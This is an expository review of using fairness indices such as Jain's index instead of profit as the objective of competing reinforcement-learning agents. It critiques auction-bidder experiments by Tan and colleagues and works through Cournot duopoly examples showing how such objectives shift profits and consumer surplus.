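# Replacing profit with a fairness index as the objective of competing learning agents

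## The question, the indices and how to judge a changed objective

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that bring more reward. In many applications several such programs, or agents, learn side by side and compete, for instance as bidders in an auction or as connections that share a network link. Each agent normally learns to maximise its own gain. A designer can instead have the agents maximise, wholly or in part, an index of how evenly the group shares the gains or of how well the group does as a whole. Researchers have tried or analysed such changes for auction bidders, firms, players of two-person dilemmas, simulated commons, network traffic, road users and language models that set prices.

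*Learning to Bid Long-Term* (Tan, Khalili and Karl, 2022) reports that no bidder earned less when a fairness index replaced profit as the objective in simulated auctions. This is surprising, since one would expect the change to reduce at least some agents' earnings. How far the result generalizes depends on what the index rewards, who adopts it, and whose money the agents are earning.

### Learners that are each other's environment

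A reinforcement learning agent has a policy, a rule that gives it an action for every state of its environment. At each step the agent observes the state, acts and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A run from start to finish is called an episode. The agent aims to maximize its total reward over the episode, often with later rewards discounted.

An agent learns by making small corrections to its estimates of what each action is worth. If it estimates that a bid is worth 5 and the bid then earns 9, a step size of one tenth raises the estimate to 5.4, and the agent will choose that bid somewhat more often. In longer tasks, the agent adds its estimate of the next state's value to the reward, so credit for a late success passes back, one step at a time, to the moves that led to it. Working out which moves, and which agents' moves, deserve the credit is called the credit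 assignment problem. It is harder when the reward comes only at the end of an episode or when several agents contributed to it. The procedure is the same whatever the reward measures, so a designer can replace one reward with another without changing the rest of the algorithm.

The usual model for several learners is the Markov game, which *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to the computer scientist Michael Littman. Each agent has its own reward function, but the rewards and the next state depend on everyone's actions. The other agents are therefore part of each agent's environment, and they keep changing as they learn. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy doesn't. For example, the bid worth 5.4 may be worth 2 once the rivals have learned to beat it. The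 convergence guarantees that hold for a single learner fail when the environment changes in this way.

If learning settles, it naturally settles at an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains, by its own objective, by changing alone. A game can have more than one equilibrium. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) uses the textbook case of two people who want to go out together but disagree on where. Going to the cinema together gives them 2 and 1, going to the ballet together gives them 1 and 2, and going to different places gives each of them 0. Both joint outings are equilibria, and each favours a different person.

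An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two cooperators might earn 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each instead of 3. This is a social dilemma, a game in which each agent's pursuit of its own payoff leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would. Repeating the game without end helps only partly, because learners can end up in a good equilibrium or a bad one. As *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) recalls, mutual tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) is then an equilibrium, but so is unconditional defection by both, which gives each a lower return.

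### Four ways to change an objective

An agent's payoff is what it earns in the original game, such as money, apples or data throughput. Its training reward is the number that the learning algorithm maximises. The two are ordinarily the same, but changing the objective makes them different. We then still need to measure the payoff as before, because a high score on the new reward shows only that the training worked.

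The most drastic change is full replacement, where an index replaces the payoff in the training reward. Suppose both players in the dilemma above receive the sum of the two payoffs as their reward. Against a cooperator, cooperating now yields 6 and defecting yields 5; against a defector, cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields 2. Cooperation is therefore the best reply to either move, so the equilibrium shifts to mutual cooperation even though the game's payoffs are unchanged.

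Full replacement runs into a technical difficulty in larger environments because most indices are not sums of step-by-step rewards. Whom to favour at each step depends on what each party has received so far, so a policy that looks only at the current state may fall well short of the best one. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for a single learner that serves several users. They also proved that, for an index built on the product of payoffs, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in general, assuming the standard conjecture that P differs from NP.

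A mixed objective adds something to the agent's own payoff. The simplest form is own payoff plus w times the others' payoffs, where w is the altruism weight, with 0 being selfish and 1 counting everyone equally. In the same dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator brings more reward than exploiting it when w is above two thirds, because 3 + 3w then exceeds 5. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) uses a different mixture, (1 − β) times the group's total plus β times a fairness measure, with β between 0 and 1.

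The designer can also keep the reward after each step unchanged and change only the long-term signal, a reward that comes rarely, perhaps once per episode. The auction bidders of Tan and colleagues are an example. An index of accumulated payoffs suits this form because its final value is known only late. How strongly it influences behaviour depends on how the algorithm passes the rare signal back to individual steps.

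Finally, with a constraint, the agent still maximises its payoff, but only among policies that keep the index above some floor. Above that floor, the index has no further influence. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) lists fairness constraints among the existing remedies for uneven rewards in teams of learning agents, alongside methods that train directly for an even distribution. It criticises both on the grounds that training shapes behaviour only in the states that occur during training, so a policy that shares rewards evenly in those states can share them very unevenly in others.

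Kumar and Yeoh raise the more basic objection that methods that put fairness into the reward typically assume agents are willing to sacrifice their own utility, which agents with competing goals may have no reason to do. This matters little if one designer trains every agent, but it is a serious problem if the agents belong to rival owners. In that case, a designer may do better to change the rules than the rewards. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi do this with a mediator, a separate learner that decides who moves first in each round. In the cinema-or-ballet game, the payoffs are 2 and 1 every round if the same player always moves first. If the players alternate, each averages 1.5 without becoming any less selfish.

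### The indices

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the payoffs of n agents. The utilitarian sum is

Σ xᵢ

and it ignores how the total divides. Fan and colleagues give the standard complaint: the sum prefers payoffs of 10 and 0 to payoffs of 4 and 4. The minimum, min xᵢ, goes to the other extreme and registers only the worst-off agent.

Jain's index comes from computer networking. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, wanted a measure that works for any number of users, does not change with the unit of measurement, stays between 0 and 1, and responds to every small shift in the allocation. They proposed

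J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (n Σ xᵢ²).

In their example, twenty dollars is divided among a hundred people. The index is 1 if everyone gets twenty cents, and 0.10 if ten people get two dollars each and the rest get nothing. In general, if k people out of n share everything equally, the index is k/n, so its lowest possible value is 1/n, when one person has everything. The index also equals 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

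The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents and relates them to the total:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σ xᵢ).

It is 0 when all payoffs are equal and close to 1 when one agent in a large group takes everything, so here a lower number means more equality.

Proportional fairness is the sum of the logarithms,

Σ log xᵢ,

for positive payoffs. Maximising it is the same as maximising the product of the payoffs, which economists call Nash welfare. The outcome that does so is Nash's bargaining solution, which, as *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) warns, has nothing to do with Nash equilibrium beyond the name.

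Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, placed proportional fairness in a family with one adjustable parameter, now known as α-fairness:

F = Σ xᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α) for α ≠ 1, and F = Σ log xᵢ for α = 1.

The parameter α sets how quickly extra payoff loses its value as an agent gets richer. One more unit for an agent that already has x adds about 1/x^α to the index. At α = 0 every unit counts the same and the index is the plain sum. At α = 1 a unit for an agent with 10 counts three times as much as a unit for an agent with 30, and at α = 2 nine times as much. As α grows without limit, the best allocation approaches the max-min one, which puts the worst-off first. The usual criticism, which *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) repeats, is that it is hard to tell in advance which α suits an application.

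Three sets of payoffs are enough to separate these measures (logarithms are natural):

| Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Jain's index | Gini | Product | Sum of logs | α-fairness, α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 6.91 | −0.30 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3.00 |
| (30, 20, 10) | 60 | 10 | 0.857 | 0.222 | 6,000 | 8.70 | −0.18 |

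### What goes wrong when Jain's index is the goal

The first two rows have the same Jain's index, although the agents in the second are ten times poorer. The index's inventors saw this as an advantage because they wanted a number that describes how a resource is divided, whatever its amount. They left the choice of what to measure to the user. Ignoring the amount becomes a weakness when the index is used as an objective. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma train on Jain's index alone, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each give them a reward of 1, while a lone defection gives 0.5. Both equal outcomes are equilibria, and the reward does not favour mutual cooperation, although its payoff is three times as high.

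The third row is worse. Moving from payoffs of (10, 10, 10) to (30, 20, 10) makes two agents richer and leaves the other unchanged, yet Jain's index falls from 1 to 0.857. An index is strictly monotone if it rises whenever some payoff rises and none falls. Legrand and Touati (2007) state in *How to measure efficiency?* that maximising such an index always leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome, where no agent can gain without another losing. Jain's index is not monotone, so maximising it carries no such guarantee. The Gini coefficient fails on the same example. The minimum fails more mildly because it scores the first and third rows equally. Researchers therefore usually define max-min fairness in stages, considering the worst-off agent first, then the next worst-off, and so on.

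One can use the theorems of Jain and colleagues to calculate how much payoff an agent would destroy to raise the index. If the other two agents' payoffs are fixed at 20 and 10, the index is highest when the third agent's payoff is (20² + 10²)/(20 + 10), or about 16.7. A third agent that earns 30 and trains only on Jain's index therefore maximizes its objective by discarding about 13.3. This raises the index from 0.857 to 0.933, but the other two agents gain nothing.

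Jain's index does not always pull payoffs down, since adding the same amount to every agent's payoff raises the index, as its inventors also proved. The payoffs (40, 30, 20), for example, score 0.931. Where the total is fixed, or where a game's equal outcomes are also its rich ones, an agent can pursue the index with little or no loss of total payoff. But something other than the index then has to favour higher payoffs, such as the structure of the game or a payoff term that remains in the training reward. Kumar and Yeoh say that purely distributional measures like variance, Gini and Jain are normally combined with total utility.

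Combining them raises a problem of units. If the objective is (1 − β) times the sum plus β times Jain's index, then with the payoffs in the table, (30, 20, 10) scores higher than (10, 10, 10) until β exceeds 0.995. With the same payoffs expressed in thousands, the switch comes at about 0.17. Fairness can therefore hardly matter or dominate at a weight of one half, depending on the scale of the payoffs, and readers can learn little from a reported weight without knowing that scale.

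Two further problems concern the payoffs used in the formula. Jain's index requires payoffs of zero or more, but bidders who pay to take part in auctions they lose can easily end up with negative payoffs. Three agents that each lose 10 would score a perfect 1. The result also depends on whether the index is calculated for each episode or from payoffs averaged over episodes. Fan and colleagues describe a policy that tosses a coin to decide which of two users gets everything. Both receive the same on average, so Jain's index of the averages is 1, but its value in every episode is 0.5, the lowest possible for two users. The right figure depends on whether the users can wait for their payoffs to even out.

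### Comparing payoffs agent by agent

Even a well-behaved index does not show whether each agent still earns at least what it earned before. Nash welfare, the product of the payoffs, is strictly monotone for positive payoffs, yet a change from (30, 20, 10) to (20, 20, 20) raises it from 6,000 to 8,000 while the first agent loses a third of its payoff. The average can also rise when an agent loses. From (10, 10, 10) to (30, 20, 5), it goes from 10 to 18.3 while the third agent's payoff halves. A test therefore has to compare each agent's payoff, as originally defined, under the old and new objectives, with the same game and learning algorithm. Since learners can settle in different equilibria, one run under each objective is weak evidence.

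The effect of a new objective also depends on which agents adopt it. A player in the prisoner's dilemma that trains on the sum of payoffs earns 3 against another player that does the same. Against a selfish player it still cooperates, because 0 + 5 exceeds 1 + 1, so its own payoff falls from 1 to 0 while its opponent's rises from 1 to 5. A result for a group in which everyone changed therefore doesn't show how an agent would fare if it changed alone, or if it stayed selfish while the others changed.

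The agents may also gain at other people's expense. Two sellers that learn to value each other's profits may both earn more by charging their customers more. If both profits rise by the same amount, every index above improves or stays the same, as long as the formula covers only the sellers. Judging the change therefore requires total surplus, which counts the gains of everyone affected, including buyers and others who are not learning agents. An experiment that reports only the agents' payoffs cannot show whether total surplus rose.

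## Auction bidders rewarded with Jain's index

Winning an auction brings immediate money but can tie up funds or capacity that the bidder could have used better later. A program that optimizes only for its next payoff may do badly over a long series of auctions. Tan and colleagues built a learning algorithm, DRACO2, that accounts for these delayed effects. It beat simpler algorithms, but when all six bidders used it, some did much worse than others. To reduce this gap, Tan and colleagues replaced each bidder's long-term profit signal with Jain's index.

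### The two auctions

Six bidders face one broker, a program that does not learn. At every time step the broker offers one item or contract, and any free bidder may enter. The broker scores each bid and picks the highest, breaking ties at random. The winner receives a payoff, and every other entrant pays a fixed participation cost. A bidder can also back off (sit out for a while), which has a cost in the general model too.

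Each bidder has a pool of wealth that grows with its payoffs and shrinks with its costs. It also pays a carrying cost at every step, so a bidder that never wins slowly runs out of money. When the pool is empty, the bidder pays a penalty and starts again with the initial amount. A game lasts 150 steps, after which all bidders restart with the same wealth. A bidder cannot bid more than it has, and a winner cannot enter new auctions until its period of service ends.

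In the first version, a first-price reverse auction, the bidders are sellers and the broker is a buyer that prefers a low price for a long service. Long-term energy contracts are a typical example. A seller that wins at price b for d time steps receives b·d. The formula includes no cost of supply, so the sellers' only costs are those of losing, waiting and carrying on.

The second version is a second-price forward auction, in which the broker sells and the bidders buy. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, p. The winner's payoff is (b − p)·d, where d is the same for everyone.

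The rule for winning the reverse auction is unclear. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Decision-Making* (Tan, 2023), describes the same experiment but says that the highest product of price and duration wins, even in the reverse auction. Taken literally, this would favour sellers that ask for more, although both texts say that the lowest bid wins the reverse auction. The forward auction also differs from a textbook second-price auction, in which the winner gains the item's value to it minus the price. Here the winner's own bid replaces the value, so for a given second-highest bid, a higher winning bid produces a higher recorded payoff. It is therefore hard to say how the simulated payoffs would translate into real earnings.

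### How a DRACO2 bidder learns

At each step, a free bidder decides whether to enter and at what price. DRACO2 combines four techniques to make and improve these decisions.

Each bidder learns through fictitious self-play, in which it maintains two strategies. The first is an average of its own past behaviour, which a neural network learns by predicting the bidder's past actions from its wealth and public facts such as the last price. The second is a best response to its current rivals, learned through reinforcement learning. The bidder mixes the two, giving the best response a weight of 1/t at step t. As this weight shrinks, the bidder's behaviour becomes steadier and easier for its rivals to learn against. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method converges only in certain classes of games and need not reach an equilibrium in this one.

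The best response comes from actor-critic learning, which uses two networks. The critic estimates how promising the current state is. The actor produces a normal distribution over prices and back-off values, from which the bidder draws its action. If the back-off value is above a preset threshold, the bidder enters; otherwise it sits out. After each step, the algorithm compares the result with what it expected:

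δ = u − ū + V(S′) − V(S).

Here u is the payoff just received, ū is a running average of past payoffs, and V(S) and V(S′) are the critic's estimates before and after the step. Similar bids become more likely when δ is positive and less likely when it is negative. Bidders cannot observe each other's wealth or intentions, so the state includes prices from several recent rounds as indirect evidence about rivals.

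The short-term algorithm, which serves as a benchmark, uses only these two techniques. DRACO2 adds curiosity, a reward for exploring. A network called the forward model predicts the next state, and its squared error, L_f, is part of the bidder's reward. This encourages the bidder to seek situations it cannot yet predict, and the reward shrinks as the predictions improve. A second network, the inverse model, infers from successive states which action the bidder took. Training it helps the algorithm identify the features of the auction that the bidder can influence.

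The final addition, an attention network, handles the long-term signal. When the signal arrives at the end of the game, the network learns to reproduce the payoffs from a batch of recent steps, followed by the signal itself. In doing so, it assigns each step a weight, ε, according to how relevant the step was to the signal. The weights sum to 1. Between signals, the network keeps producing weights but does not train.

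### Where the index enters the reward

The reward at each step is

r = ξL_f + (1 − ξ)εu,

where ξ is a fixed number that balances exploration against earnings. Suppose that ξ is 0.1, the prediction error is 0.5 and a sale brings a payoff of 12. If the step has a weight of 0.05, the reward is 0.59. If it has a weight of 0.01, the reward is only about 0.16. The attention network can therefore make the same sale count for much more or much less.

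With the profit signal, each bidder's reward at the end of the game is its own accumulated payoff. The fairness signal instead gives all six bidders the same reward, which is Jain's index of the broker's payments to them during the game. The broker knows every payment, so it can calculate the index without revealing private information about any bidder.

The auction payoff u stays in the formula in both cases, and the index affects the reward only through the weights ε. The index is far from fully replacing profit, since the bidders still get their reward mainly by earning money.

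The formula also limits what the index can achieve. Attention weights are normally positive, so they can only shrink or enlarge existing payoffs and costs. They cannot turn a profitable sale into a loss or reward a bidder for staying out, because a step with a payoff of zero contributes zero whatever its weight.

A more serious problem is that the weight reflects how relevant a step was to the final index, and a sale that made payments more unequal may be just as relevant as one that made them more equal. On a literal reading, the formula enlarges the payoff from both. If the broker sent out 1 minus Jain's index instead, the network could end up with the same weights, so it is unclear why the bidders would learn to raise the index. They may have become less aggressive only because they no longer received the profit signal. A run with a reversed or random signal would have tested this, but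 Tan and colleagues report none.

The thesis gives a formula without this problem. Tan multiplies the long-term signal by 0.5 and adds it to the utility from the auction, so a higher index directly raises the reward. This is a mixed objective in the usual sense. However, with six bidders, Jain's index lies between 1/6 and 1, so it can change the added term by at most about 0.42 per game. Accumulated payoff has no such narrow range. Switching from profit to the index may therefore have weakened the long-term signal as well as changed its content, and a weaker signal could itself make the bidders less aggressive. The 2022 paper links to public code, which could show which formula produced the results.

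The index is computed from payments rather than payoffs. Payments are never negative, which avoids the trouble that Jain's index has with losses, but they leave out the costs of taking part. Suppose two sellers each receive 100 in a game, and each lost auction costs a seller 1. If one loses 10 auctions and the other loses 90, their payments are equal, although one keeps 90 and the other keeps 10, before any other costs. In the forward auction the bidders pay the broker, so an index of payments presumably measures whether they spend equal amounts, even though two buyers who spend the same can gain very different amounts.

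### What the six bidders earned

Tan and colleagues began with a mixed group of bidders that all pursued profit. Two used the short-term algorithm, two used a version with curiosity but no attention network, and two used DRACO2. The DRACO2 bidders earned the most and the short-term bidders the least. Jain's index was low, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the DRACO2 bidders succeeded at the others' expense.

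They then gave all six bidders DRACO2, still with the profit signal. The group's total payoff was higher than in the mixed group, but in the reverse auction only four of the six reached the maximum accumulated payoff. All six used the same algorithm, and Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the bidders' aggressive and selfish behaviour. Tan adds in the thesis that the bidders fall into different patterns of behaviour over time, some of which help a bidder win but harm the group.

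Finally, all six bidders received Jain's index as their long-term signal. In the reverse auction, their average accumulated payoff rose and the index rose sharply. Total payoff also rose in the forward auction. Tan and colleagues conclude that every bidder earned more.

Tan and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. They present the payoffs as curves rather than numbers, and the curves comparing the two signals are averages over the six bidders, which can hide individual losses. Suppose four bidders earn 100 each and two earn 40, for an average of 80 and a Jain's index of 0.89. If all six then earn 90, the average and the index both rise, but four bidders are each worse off by 10. We could rule this out if the new average were as high as the old maximum and all six earned the same. The paper says that all six can reach the maximum, but it shows separate curves for the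 six bidders only under the profit signal.

The comparison also rests on two independent simulations, one for each signal, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs. That variation could be large, because six bidders using the same algorithm received quite different payoffs within a single simulation. Tan and colleagues list the small number of agents and the simplicity of the auctions as limitations, and propose tests with more agents and different goals for each.

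The most important gap is that no run uses the index as the reward for only some of the bidders. If the bidders belong to different firms, each firm would want to see the results of such a run before changing its own program.

Still, the result is plausible for this game. A seller that is busy with one contract cannot take another, so it loses nothing when the next contract goes to a free rival. Long contracts can even force the sellers to take turns. If each winner is busy for the five steps after its win, then once all six have won a contract, exactly one seller is free at any step. Each seller then gets an equal share, which is also the most it could take, regardless of the training reward.

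### Who pays for the higher payoffs

Tan and colleagues also report that social welfare increased, but they measure it as the bidders' total payoff, which excludes the broker's. In the reverse auction, the broker is the buyer and pays the sellers, so the sellers' total payoff can rise either because they waste less or because the broker pays more.

Consider a simple example with made-up numbers. The winner of a contract receives 12, each of the five losers pays an entry cost of 1, and backing off is free. If all six sellers enter, their joint payoff is 12 − 5 = 7. They can raise it to 12 in two ways:

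| | All enter, price 12 | One enters at a time, price 12 | All enter, price 17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer pays | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Losers' entry costs | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sellers' joint payoff | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Change in total surplus | – | +5 | 0 |

If the sellers take turns, they save the entry costs and the buyer pays the same as before. If they all enter at a price of 17, they save no entry costs but gain 5 at the buyer's expense. Over six auctions in which each seller wins once, each seller earns 12 in either case, and Jain's index of the payments is 1. Tan and colleagues report only average payoff and fairness for this comparison, and both are the same in the two cases. Without prices, we can't tell whether the sellers took turns, raised their prices, or did some of each.

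Taking turns may also lead to higher prices. A seller that enters alone has no rival to undercut it. The paper gives no price above which the buyer refuses to deal, and the only limit it states is the seller's own pool of wealth. If the sellers took turns at a price of 17, they would earn 17 per contract, and the buyer would again pay 5 more than before.

The example assumes that backing off is free. If losing costs c and backing off costs q, taking turns raises the joint payoff by 5(c − q) per contract. With c at 1 and q at 0.5, the gain is 2.5, compared with 5 when backing off is free. If backing off costs as much as losing, taking turns saves nothing, and any increase in the joint payoff must come from elsewhere, most obviously the buyer.

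In the forward auction, the bidders gain when the second-highest bid falls, and the seller loses by the same amount. Suppose the winner bids 20, the next bid is 15, and the service lasts one step. The winner's payoff is 5, the five losers pay 1 each, and the joint payoff is 0. If four of the losers instead back off for free and the remaining rival bids 5, the winner's payoff is 15, the rival pays 1, and the joint payoff is 14. Of this increase, 4 comes from saved entry costs and 10 from the seller. Tan and colleagues note that such auctions are common for public goods, where the aim is welfare rather than the seller's profit. The seller's lost income may then matter less, but total surplus still has to include it.

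This also matters in practice because the broker, as the buyer, would calculate the index and send it to the bidders. It has little reason to do so if the signal leads its suppliers to charge more, and it would at least want to monitor prices alongside the index.

### Jain's index and market concentration

Jain's index has a close relative in economics. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. If sᵢ is bidder i's share of all payments, then

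H = Σ sᵢ² and J = 1/(nH).

Dividing the top and bottom of Jain's formula by the squared total gives the second formula. With six bidders, H is 1/6 if the shares are equal. If four bidders share everything equally and two get nothing, H is 1/4 and J is about 0.67. Tan and colleagues describe Jain's index as the reciprocal of a normalised Herfindahl–Hirschman index.

For a fixed number of bidders, raising Jain's index is therefore the same as lowering concentration. Low concentration gives buyers several sellers to choose from, but this only helps them if the sellers compete for each contract. A cartel whose members take turns winning contracts of equal value also has the lowest possible concentration and the maximum Jain's index of 1. An outside observer would need prices, or at least the number of sellers that entered each auction, to distinguish such a cartel from healthy competition.

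### Later work with vehicles as bidders

Tan's thesis, a follow-up from the same group, includes the results of the 2022 experiment and renames the algorithm MALFOY. Tan slightly softens the paper's claim that one can maximise both individual gain and social welfare, concluding that one can increase both. Tan also points out that independent, selfish agents need not respect a system objective such as fairness.

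The thesis goes on to a more realistic setting in which vehicles bid for computing time. A self-driving car may have to analyse camera images faster than its own computer can, so it sends the task to a nearby computing site. A roadside unit holds a second-price auction for the available slots. A request fails if the unit rejects it or if the site does not finish it before its deadline. Tan's test of MALFOY in this setting uses each vehicle's own payoff as the long-term signal, so it provides no evidence about Jain's index.

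Results from an earlier algorithm in the thesis suggest that bidders can become more equal without a fairness index. In a simulation with 30 vehicles, 14% of requests failed under the algorithm, compared with 20% when vehicles did not learn. In a related setting, vehicles with smaller budgets improved the most, because they learned to wait when they couldn't afford to bid high. Their reward included a term for system load, but not Jain's index. The option to wait seems to explain some of the improvement in equality that one might otherwise credit to a fairness objective.

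*Multi-Objective Optimization Using Adaptive Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Khalili and Karl, 2024) also uses Jain's index, as one of several goals. Its algorithm, MOODY, combines a vehicle's immediate gain from the auction, its rate of failed requests, the use of the system's resources, and Jain's index of payments. The weights on the immediate gain and on resource use sum to 1, as do the weights on the failure rate and on the index. The simulator draws the weights at random and changes them over time, so at any moment the weight on fairness differs between vehicles, and it can be 0.

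Tan reports in the thesis that Jain's index averaged 0.92 when all vehicles used MOODY, compared with 0.89 for MALFOY and 0.86 for plain actor-critic learning. The vehicles' utility was 46% higher than with MALFOY and 77% higher than with actor-critic learning, and their failure rates were 16% and 30% lower. Individual and collective results thus improved together, but this doesn't show that the index caused the improvement, because MOODY also trains differently. Its bidders start from a shared model that combines what many bidders have learned, and they retrain whenever their predictions get worse. The actor-critic bidders do not retrain. Isolating the effect of the index would require running MOODY with and without it.

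Tan also finds that higher fairness accompanies lower failure rates. Tan and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that this is why vehicles with different weights get similar results on both goals. If so, a vehicle gives up little by pursuing fairness, but the index may also add little to what the vehicle would achieve by reducing its own failures. Tan also reports that bidders compete for individual payoff when computing time is scarce and cooperate on the system's goals when it is plentiful. In the training environment, which had enough capacity for everyone, failure rates came close to 0 and Jain's index came close to 1.

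The thesis also includes the nearest thing to a test of partial adoption, in which Tan mixed MOODY and MALFOY bidders in different proportions and compared their failure rates. MOODY bidders did about as well in mixed groups as among themselves, while MALFOY bidders did better, and the gap between the two algorithms halved. Overall fairness also improved, even with only a few MOODY bidders. It is encouraging that the bidders with the broader objective did not suffer from the presence of the others. But the two groups differed in their algorithms as well as their objectives, so a bidder that changed only its objective might fare differently. The comparison also concerns failed requests rather than money. Tan reports that the load on the sellers of computing time varied 19% less with MOODY than with MALFOY, but does not report how much the vehicles paid them.

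## Firms that give up profit as their objective

Tan and colleagues reported neither what the buyer paid nor how a bidder would fare if it alone adopted the index. For a market with two firms, simple algebra settles both questions. Two firms make the same product, and each decides how much to produce. The price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1's profit is

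q₁(90 − q₁ − q₂),

and firm 2's is the same with q₂ in front. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed it in 1838. The buyers' gain is the consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Here it equals half the square of total output. Profits plus consumer surplus make up total surplus.

To find the equilibrium, we need each firm's best response, the output that maximises its objective for a given output of the other firm.

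### When both firms change

| Objective of both firms | Firm 1's best response | Output of each | Price | Profit of each | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own profit | 45 − q₂/2 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Sum of profits | 45 − q₂ | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |
| Product of profits | 30 − q₂/3 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |
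| Total surplus | 90 − q₂ | 45 | 10 | 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |
| Jain's index | q₂ | any equal outputs | – | undetermined | – | – |

When a profit maximiser produces one more unit, the price falls for both firms, but it counts only the loss on its own sales. A firm that maximises the sum of profits also counts its rival's loss, so two such firms hold total output at 45, the monopoly level. Each firm gains 112.5, buyers lose 787.5, and total surplus falls by 562.5. In effect, the firms have formed a cartel without communicating. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, remark that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits could be illegal for this reason.

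The sum of profits also doesn't determine how much each firm produces. Any two outputs that add up to 45 are an equilibrium, and the table lists only the equal split. If one firm makes 30 and the other 15, they earn 1,350 and 675, so the smaller firm is worse off than under ordinary competition. Both gain only if each makes more than 20. The product of profits doesn't have this problem, because its only equilibrium with positive profits is 22.5 each. But two losses also multiply to a positive number, so a program that maximised the raw product could raise its score without limit by flooding the market. The sum of logarithms avoids this because it is undefined for losses.

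Firms that maximise total surplus keep producing as long as a buyer values the next unit at more than its cost of 10. The price falls to cost, and buyers get all the surplus. A designer who asks for "welfare" can therefore get the best or the worst outcome for buyers, depending on whether the formula includes buyers' surplus.

When both firms maximize Jain's index, each copies the other's output. Both earn the same margin per unit, so their profits are equal whenever their outputs are. The index is at its maximum of 1 whether each firm makes 22.5 units and earns 1,012.5 or makes 40 units and earns 400. The outputs two learning programs would end up with depend on where they start and how they learn.

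### When one firm changes alone

Now let firm 1 change its objective while firm 2 goes on maximising its own profit.

| Firm 1's objective | Outputs | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Consumer surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own profit | 30 and 30 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Sum of profits | 0 and 45 | 0 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 |
| Product of profits | 18 and 36 | 648 | 1,296 | 1,458 |
| Jain's index | 30 and 30 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
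| Total surplus | 90 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,050 |

When firm 1 maximizes the sum of both firms' profits, it ends up giving the whole market to firm 2. Joint profit is highest at a total output of 45, so firm 1 first cuts its own output from 30 to 15. Firm 2 responds to the higher price by expanding to 37.5, firm 1 cuts to 7.5, firm 2 expands to 41.25, and so on until firm 1 produces nothing. Firm 1 then gets the highest possible training reward, a joint profit of 2,025, but its own payoff is zero.

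Maximising the product keeps firm 1 from this extreme, because the product is zero if either firm earns nothing. Firm 1 still produces less than a profit maximiser would, firm 2 raises its output to make up part of the difference, and firm 1 loses 28% of its profit.

Firm 1 loses no profit by maximizing Jain's index instead of profit. It matches firm 2's output, and 30 is the only output at which firm 2, once matched, has no reason to change its own. This assumes that firm 2 takes firm 1's output as given, as a simple learner does. If firm 2 understood that firm 1 was copying it, it would cut its output to 22.5 and wait for firm 1 to follow. Each firm would then earn 1,012.5, at the buyers' expense.

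None of these objectives raises firm 1's own profit, but maximising its profit minus firm 2's does, although that is the opposite of a fair objective. Firm 1's best response is then to produce 45 units whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2's best response is 22.5 units, which gives profits of 1,012.5 for firm 1 and 506.25 for firm 2. In terms of the altruism weight w, the sum of profits corresponds to w = 1 and the difference to w = −1. In this market, spite raises the profit of a firm that changes its objective alone, while altruism lowers it.

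### Objectives chosen for their effect on a rival

The economist John Vickers pointed out in 1985 that when firms' decisions affect each other, the firms that aim for the highest profit aren't necessarily the ones that earn it. Economists study this as strategic delegation, in which an owner who cares only about profit hires a manager and gives them a different goal.

In Fershtman and Judd's model, the owners first choose contracts at the same time. The managers then learn both contracts and choose outputs. Each manager maximises

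λ × profit + (1 − λ) × sales revenue,

where the owner sets λ. Costs enter only through profit, so the manager acts as if a unit cost λ times its true cost. With λ at 0, the manager maximises revenue and treats production as free. If firm 1 alone does this in our market, the outputs are about 36.7 and 26.7, and the profits are about 978 and 711.

Firm 1's owner can do even better by setting λ at −1.25. The manager then behaves as if each unit brought in a bonus of 12.5 instead of costing 10, and produces 45 units. Fershtman and Judd point out that owners may penalise profits in this way if costs are low enough. Profits are again 1,012.5 for firm 1 and 506.25 for firm 2. The contract gives firm 1's owner the advantage of a Stackelberg leader, a firm that commits to its output first and leaves the other to respond, even though both managers choose at the same time.

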